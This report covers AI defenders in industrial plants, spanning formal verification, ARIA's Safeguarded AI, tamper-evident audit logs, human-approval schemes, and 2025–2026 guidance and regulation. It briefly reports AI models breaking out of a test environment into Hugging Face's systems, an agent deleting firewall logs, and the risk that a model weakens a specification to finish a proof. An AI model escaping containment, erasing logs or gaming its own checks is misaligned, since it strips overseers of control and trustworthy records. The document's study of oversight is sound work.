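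According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition for this type of file had 21 input fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to the component that interprets the file. Earlier files accepted anything in the last field, so the interpreter never tried to read the missing value. The new file required a specific value there, so the interpreter read past the end of its list. Because this part of Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel, the whole machine crashed.

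A validator had passed the file before release because the file matched the definition with 21 fields. According to SecurityWeek, CrowdStrike lacked a specific test that could have caught the problem.

An enforcement point works in much the same way, with a policy file that changes often and an interpreter that seldom does. A proof that the interpreter never reads outside its own memory, whatever the file contains, would have prevented the CrowdStrike crash, and verification tools handle this kind of property well. But a file that the interpreter reads correctly can still contain a disastrous rule, and sending each update to a few machines first protects against that. By 29 July, ten days after the outage, CrowdStrike had about 99% of its Windows sensors back online. A waterworks whose HMIs and enforcement point took the same faulty update could lose both at once.

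### The dispute over guaranteed safety

The same gaps are central to a wider argument about AI. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that only proof can guarantee control of AI systems that surpass people. No system can prove a false theorem, however intelligent it is, and checking a proof is easy even if finding it was hard. An untrusted AI could therefore attach a safety proof to each action it recommends, and simple, trusted hardware could check the proof before the action is taken. Tegmark and Omohundro want critical infrastructure to work this way, with people in charge of the specifications and AI helping to make them complete.

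One of their examples shows how much depends on the specification. They consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They also write that the code preventing an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000" for 15 years. A system with that code would meet their specification, since anyone who typed eight zeros would have valid credentials.

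Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. They accept guarantees weaker than a full proof, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using mathematical models, but bridge builders also rely on generous safety margins, and their calculations are not proofs about the finished bridge.

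Dickson makes a similar point about engineering models, which produce estimates, and argues that no machine in use today comes with a proof of how it will behave in the physical world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, a verification tool had ruled out certain bugs in its software but had not proved that the rover would land safely. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect code would leave the other 80%. Dickson also doubts that a buyer can confirm that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Attestation can confirm this for software, but it can't detect a swapped valve.

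Dickson argues that proving a DNA synthesiser harmless would require simulating whole human bodies for years. One reader objected that the proposal is less ambitious than the one Dickson attacks. It includes a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, which is a far narrower claim than harmlessness. Omohundro replied that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify existing ones.

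These replies work well for a defender behind an enforcement point, because a rule like "Never order the last running PLC to stop" is much closer to a list of forbidden pathogens than to "do no harm". They work less well for old plants, which nobody designed for verification and which operators can't replace quickly. Dickson expects verified code to be worthwhile where AI runs power plants and water treatment, so on infrastructure the two sides mostly disagree about whether a proof about code and a simplified model should be called a guarantee about the plant.

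Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also favours using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. One reason is that systems restricted to verified tools would struggle to compete with general-purpose AI. This objection is weaker for an AI system that defends a plant, because it needs only a short list of actions.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

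Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple set up and Ammann now directs. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In April 2025, nine British research teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

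ARIA has since changed course twice. In November 2025 it dropped the programme's plan to train specialised AI and moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled the planned second phase of cyber-physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, although the first-phase projects will run to completion. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes this to AI progress that outran its projections. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

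The second phase was the part of the programme closest to the problem of an AI defender in a plant. ARIA cancelled it for reasons other than a failure of the method, so the cancellation isn't evidence that the method can't work. It does mean there will be less evidence by the time the programme ends in late 2027.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) contains the one infrastructure test case, a formally verified firewall that is Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration. It would protect links in power grids, water systems and air traffic control that once had dedicated wires and now cross the internet. It would greatly strengthen the fourth premise but wouldn't help with the others, because a correctly signed command that overfills a tank would still pass through it.

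ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a related call for further projects, in which teams work in eight-week cycles and a central partner attacks each verified system. Judging by Fonseca's results, the attackers should start with the unverified code around the proofs.

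### What cheaper proofs change

ARIA is betting that the effort needed for proofs will fall steeply. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, says verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person-year. (Heiser's figure of 11 person-years covers only the first proof of functional correctness.) At that rate, a utility could never verify most of its software.

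AI has quickly made the old price per line of verified code a poor guide. On a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf models wrote code with a valid proof for 82%, 44% or 27% of tasks, depending on the proof language. In 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. Claude's security proofs for 123 open-source libraries followed in October. Most of these tasks are narrower than proving a kernel fully correct, so they don't establish a new price per line.

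*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) described considerable disagreement about whether verification was practical beyond a few expensive, life-critical projects. Cost is becoming a weak objection to verifying small components such as an enforcement point.

The time needed to write a specification hasn't fallen in the same way. Suppose a plant needs 20 days to agree on what a component must do and 100 days to prove that it does it. If AI cuts the proof to one day, the total drops from 120 days to 21, and the specification goes from a sixth of the work to nearly all of it. A machine can reject a bad proof because the rules of logic are fixed, but to reject a bad specification, someone has to know what the plant needs, and much of that knowledge is in the heads of its staff. For its modelling work, one ARIA team interviewed more than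 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains.

The zlib theorem is true and useful, but it doesn't require the program to compress anything. A program that copied every file unchanged would also satisfy it, because "decompressing" the copy would return the original. That gap is obvious, but an equivalent one in a rule about breakers might be much harder to see. Letting the same model write both the proof and the specification is also risky, because the easiest way to finish a difficult proof is to weaken the specification.

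Proofs that take little work to produce help people test a specification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that deliberately damages a program, for example by deleting a statement, and then reruns the verifier. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be incomplete. Engineers could delete the check that the other PLC is running, and if the proof still went through, they would know that the specification had never required it. With AI repairing the proofs, they could try thousands of such changes overnight. The method finds only requirements that the code meets and the specification omits. If nobody thought of the hospital's generator when writing either one, the method would miss it because the code would have no relevant line to delete.

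## Authority, human approval and audit records

The defender can disconnect the wrong screen even when the enforcement point works as designed. Someone at the plant then has to account for the mistake, which requires a record of who authorized the defender to act, under which rules and on what evidence. The plant also has to decide beforehand which actions need a person's approval.

### The record of one isolation

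In the earlier example of a forged alert, an intruder on the engineering workstation sent a PLC 20 connection requests with HMI 1's address as the sender, and the defender isolated HMI 1. A useful record of that action might contain the following:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Which software acted? | Defender 2, an identity that no person or other machine uses |
| On whose authority? | The operations manager's grant of 3 March, which covers isolating supervisory hosts until 1 June |
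| Under which rules? | Policy version 14 |
| On what evidence? | Sensor 3 counted 20 connection requests to PLC 1 within 60 seconds, with HMI 1's address as the sender |
| Which other facts did the policy use? | HMI 2 running; no isolation in the last ten minutes |
| What was the verdict? | Allow, at 02:14:08, with no approval required |
| What happened? | Switch port 7 went off at 02:14:09, and the switch confirmed it |
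| How can staff undo it? | Turn port 7 back on; otherwise this happens automatically at 02:19:09 |

The evidence entry records only what the sensor counted. If it read "HMI 1 scanned PLC 1", investigators would start with the wrong machine. The result needs a separate entry, written after the action, because a switch can fail to carry out an order the enforcement point allowed.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* recommends logging AI systems under different identities from those of users and other machines. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the night operator or the defending AI system turned off a port. But a distinct identity doesn't show who caused the action. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from allied countries, describes an attacker who misuses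 a purchasing agent's privileges to approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the trusted agent did approve the payments. The guidance also calls for authority delegated by agents to expire and for the chain of grants to be recorded, so that staff can find each person or system that passed the authority on.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

An intruder may try to alter the record afterwards. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by giving each log entry a fingerprint that depends on its contents and on the previous fingerprint. Real systems compute fingerprints with functions such as SHA-256. A toy version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new entry's contents (here a number), and keeps the last two digits.

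| Entry | Original contents | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 2 becomes 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 29 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 33 | 40 |

If the intruder changes only the contents of entry 2, its fingerprint no longer matches. If the intruder corrects that fingerprint too, entry 3 no longer matches. The toy version has only 100 possible fingerprints, so an intruder could easily find a false entry with the same fingerprint as the real one. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to find a false entry that matches.

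An intruder who can write to the whole log can still recompute every later fingerprint, which makes the chain consistent again. The chain then ends in 40, but a copy of the last fingerprint on another machine is still 33. The copy is useful only if the intruder cannot change it. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, advises collecting logs on a separate platform and protecting them from tampering. ASD recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete them. In one ASD scenario, someone asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both.

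If the enforcement point sends its latest fingerprint to the separate platform once a minute, the intruder has at most a minute to change an entry unnoticed. The fingerprints can't restore deleted entries, so the platform also needs a copy of the entries. A hash chain also doesn't detect an entry that was false when it was written.

### Replaying the verdict and explaining the proposal

An auditor can replay the enforcement decision by loading policy version 14, entering the recorded facts and checking that the verdict is again "allow". A different verdict would point to an altered record, the wrong policy version or a software fault. The record has to contain the facts themselves because, if it only referred to the asset inventory, the replay might use today's data, in which HMI 2 could be down.

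Replay also helps engineers test new rules. They could run a draft of version 15 on last year's records and list every action it would have refused. They couldn't tell how each attack would then have continued, because the refusals would have changed the situation for both the defender and the attacker.

Explaining the model's proposal is much harder. An auditor who can reproduce the proposal on a server with repeatable outputs still doesn't know why the model made it. The model's written explanation is worth keeping as a lead, but it may not be the real cause. The joint guidance on AI in operational technology leaves open whether current explanation tools are good enough for such plants.

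This matters most when the policy permits several responses. Suppose version 14 had allowed the defender to isolate either HMI 1 or the workstation. A replay would confirm that both choices were within the rules, but the model would still have made a mistake by choosing HMI 1. When a policy permits more responses, more of the outcome depends on the model's choice, which nobody may be able to explain.

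### Four approval arrangements

The KTH attacker needs 150 seconds to corrupt a tank. If the defender raises the alarm after 60 seconds, when the attacker has finished scanning a host, an isolation has to take effect within the next 90 seconds. An operator needs 60 of those seconds to examine the request properly.

That is enough time on a quiet night. But suppose a larger plant faces the same kind of attack while a faulty sensor, or the attacker, causes 30 requests for isolation at 20-second intervals:

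| Arrangement | One request | 30 requests in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Takes effect after 60 seconds | The second takes 100 seconds, which is too late, and the last takes over 20 minutes |
| Veto window of 60 seconds | Takes effect after 60 seconds unless the operator objects | The operator can examine about one in three, and the rest go ahead |
| Advance authorisation, limited to one isolation every ten minutes | Takes effect at once | One goes ahead, and the other 29 need a person or fail |
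| Review afterwards | Takes effect at once | All 30 go ahead, followed by half an hour of review |

If the operator doesn't answer, a system that needs approval before each action waits, while a system with a veto window acts once the window closes. This is the main difference between the two. An attacker can exploit either by flooding the operator with requests, which delays justified isolations under prior approval and lets false ones through under a veto window. If the operator approves every request to clear the queue, prior approval only delays actions that are in effect automatic.

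Under advance authorisation, the 29 remaining requests still queue up, as they would under Agent-Lock's rule of calling in a person after several quick actions. Grouping them into a single question, such as whether to allow three more isolations in the next ten minutes, would help.

Human review after the fact suits an action that is easily reversed, such as blocking an outside address, but not a PLC restart. Prior approval suits a restart better, though the enforcement point should still refuse the restart if the water is above the safe level, no matter who approved it.

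Approval is also only as reliable as the information behind it. An operator who sees only the model's summary will probably be misled if the model misread the log. The screen should show the sensor's count and the plant's state separately from the model's interpretation.

### Should people leave the tactical loop?

Orton, the Owl Cyber Defense executive, wants people to set strategy and leave tactical decisions to the AI. The timing in the table and recent attacks support part of this argument. By November 2026, CISA had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used language-model agents to speed up and multiply their intrusions, including at critical infrastructure organisations. But CISA is more cautious than Orton. It advises organisations to name people who may carry out containment actions that the organisation has already approved and tested. Most of the deliberation then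 happens before the attack, but a person still carries out the response.

The joint guidance states the opposing view that "humans are responsible for functional safety", where functional safety means physical safety in a plant. It warns that when an AI system directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Operators who rely heavily on AI may also lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

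The two views are partly compatible, because a person can be responsible for an action without approving it at the time. An engineer who sets a protection relay is responsible for that setting when the relay trips years later. But the engineer can work out in advance when the relay will trip, and nobody can work out a learned model's choices that way. The person who authorises the model can reasonably be held responsible for the limits set on it if even the worst choice they allow is tolerable.

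Isolating one HMI for five minutes may meet that test if the other HMI is working. Opening a breaker that supplies a hospital would meet it only under narrow conditions, such as when the hospital's generator is running. Where no such limits exist, removing human approval leaves nobody who could have foreseen the harm. Requiring approval from an overloaded operator isn't much better, because the operator is then blamed for decisions that nobody had time to examine.

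### Official guidance from 2025 and 2026

Nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Several of its recommendations bear directly on AI defenders:

- Limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays.
- Set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control when the AI performs badly.
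- Push data out of the OT network or pass it through a broker, without giving the AI system persistent access from outside. Use one-way transfers for data going to business networks.

The guidance adds that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. It is voluntary and does not ban binding actions. But under a strict reading of the third recommendation, a defender outside the OT network could only advise, as with a data diode, unless the plant added a separate, narrow path for orders through the enforcement point.

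In May 2026, ASD and its partners went further, recommending that agentic AI be used only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and that high-impact actions require prior human approval. System designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, so the agent can't classify its own proposal as harmless. System resets are one example of an action that needs approval, and six of the KTH defender's seven actions are resets. The guidance focuses on language-model agents. The KTH defender isn't one, but a language-model defender with the same actions would have to wait for human approval almost every time it acted.

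In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ASD (2026) responded that agentic AI could still greatly strengthen cyberdefence if organisations start with lower-risk uses. It asked for approval points for riskier activities, actions that people can review and reverse, and a way to halt the agents. Defenders also need a plan for who takes over when the agents are halted, because an intruder can continue the attack.

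In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train and evaluate advanced agents. The practices include a written control policy with automated enforcement, and mechanisms to stop an agent quickly. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. An action caused by an attacker's prompt injection counts as instructed, so it isn't primarily a control incident. If an AI defender wrongly isolated a system, the plant could therefore classify the incident correctly only if its record included the text the defender had read.

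The roles each party should play after an incident are still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as an area for future work.

### What binding rules require

The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) are mandatory for owners and operators of the main US power grid, but not for waterworks. The IEC 62443 standards apply only where a law, regulator or contract requires them. Morrison (2026), in *Consented and Attributable Agent Authority for Operational-Technology Control Actions*, describes both as requiring operators to identify whoever acts on a system, control what they may do and keep consequential actions auditable. By that description, an AI defender needs an identity, limits and a log, but not necessarily a person's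 approval for each action. Morrison adds that neither set of standards specifies how an agent's command should carry proof of its authority.

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (Annex III). Under the 2024 text, a high-risk system must log events automatically and allow effective human oversight, and the organisation using it must keep those logs for at least six months.

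Most AI defenders probably fall outside this category. Under Recital 55 of the 2024 text, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, though a recital only guides the interpretation of a law and is not itself a rule. A defender that only isolates hosts fits the exclusion well. One that also closes an inlet valve to prevent an overflow may not, because directly protecting the plant goes beyond cybersecurity.

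The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, even when its effects could be dangerous. A defensive system that restarts PLCs solely to remove intruders can overflow a tank just as easily as a control system can. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, which may help with borderline cases.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI have postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

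Ståhl and Romani (2026) explain in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the amendments removed machinery and its AI safety components from the directly applicable high-risk rules. The Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. They object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain, and describe a hypothetical forklift whose AI brake fails and leaves no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

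### A proposed authority envelope for commands

Morrison's document is an individual Internet-Draft from July 2026, not a standard, and it expires in January 2027. It starts from a weakness in protocols such as Modbus, which accept commands largely based on the sender's location on the network. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) promotes an approach in which network location alone is not enough to establish trust.

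Morrison proposes that each of an agent's control commands carry a signed "Command Authority Envelope". A gateway on the path to the equipment checks the envelope and refuses the command if anything required is missing, expired or impossible to verify. The requirements depend on the possible physical consequences:

| Class | Example | What the envelope must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reading a tank level | The agent's identity and an audit record, if the plant requires an envelope at all |
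| Adjust | Changing a setting within a safe range | Also the person or organisation behind the agent, and their consent to this kind of action on this equipment |
| State-change | Opening a breaker | Also a receipt showing which person approved the action at the time |

The draft distinguishes consent, which someone can give in advance, from the receipt, which records a decision about one action. A PLC restart would probably belong in the highest class, so advance consent alone wouldn't be enough. In the flood of 30 requests, nearly every justified restart would come too late.

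Morrison exempts safety functions completely. An emergency shutdown or protective relay must still work when every network and approval service is down. The exemption wouldn't cover an AI defender that closes a valve to prevent an overflow, because the command still comes from an agent. The plant would need an independent safety instrumented system for that case.

The draft lists other weaknesses. A compromised agent with valid consent can do anything the consent covers. An attacker who makes valid envelopes impossible to check can block legitimate commands. Gateways in isolated plants must verify envelopes offline, so they may keep accepting an agent's authority for a while after someone has revoked it. The draft requires each plant to set a limit on that delay, but a longer limit gives a compromised agent more time, and a shorter one makes refusals more likely when the network is down.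 No interoperable implementations exist, and Morrison asks engineers with OT experience to review the design.
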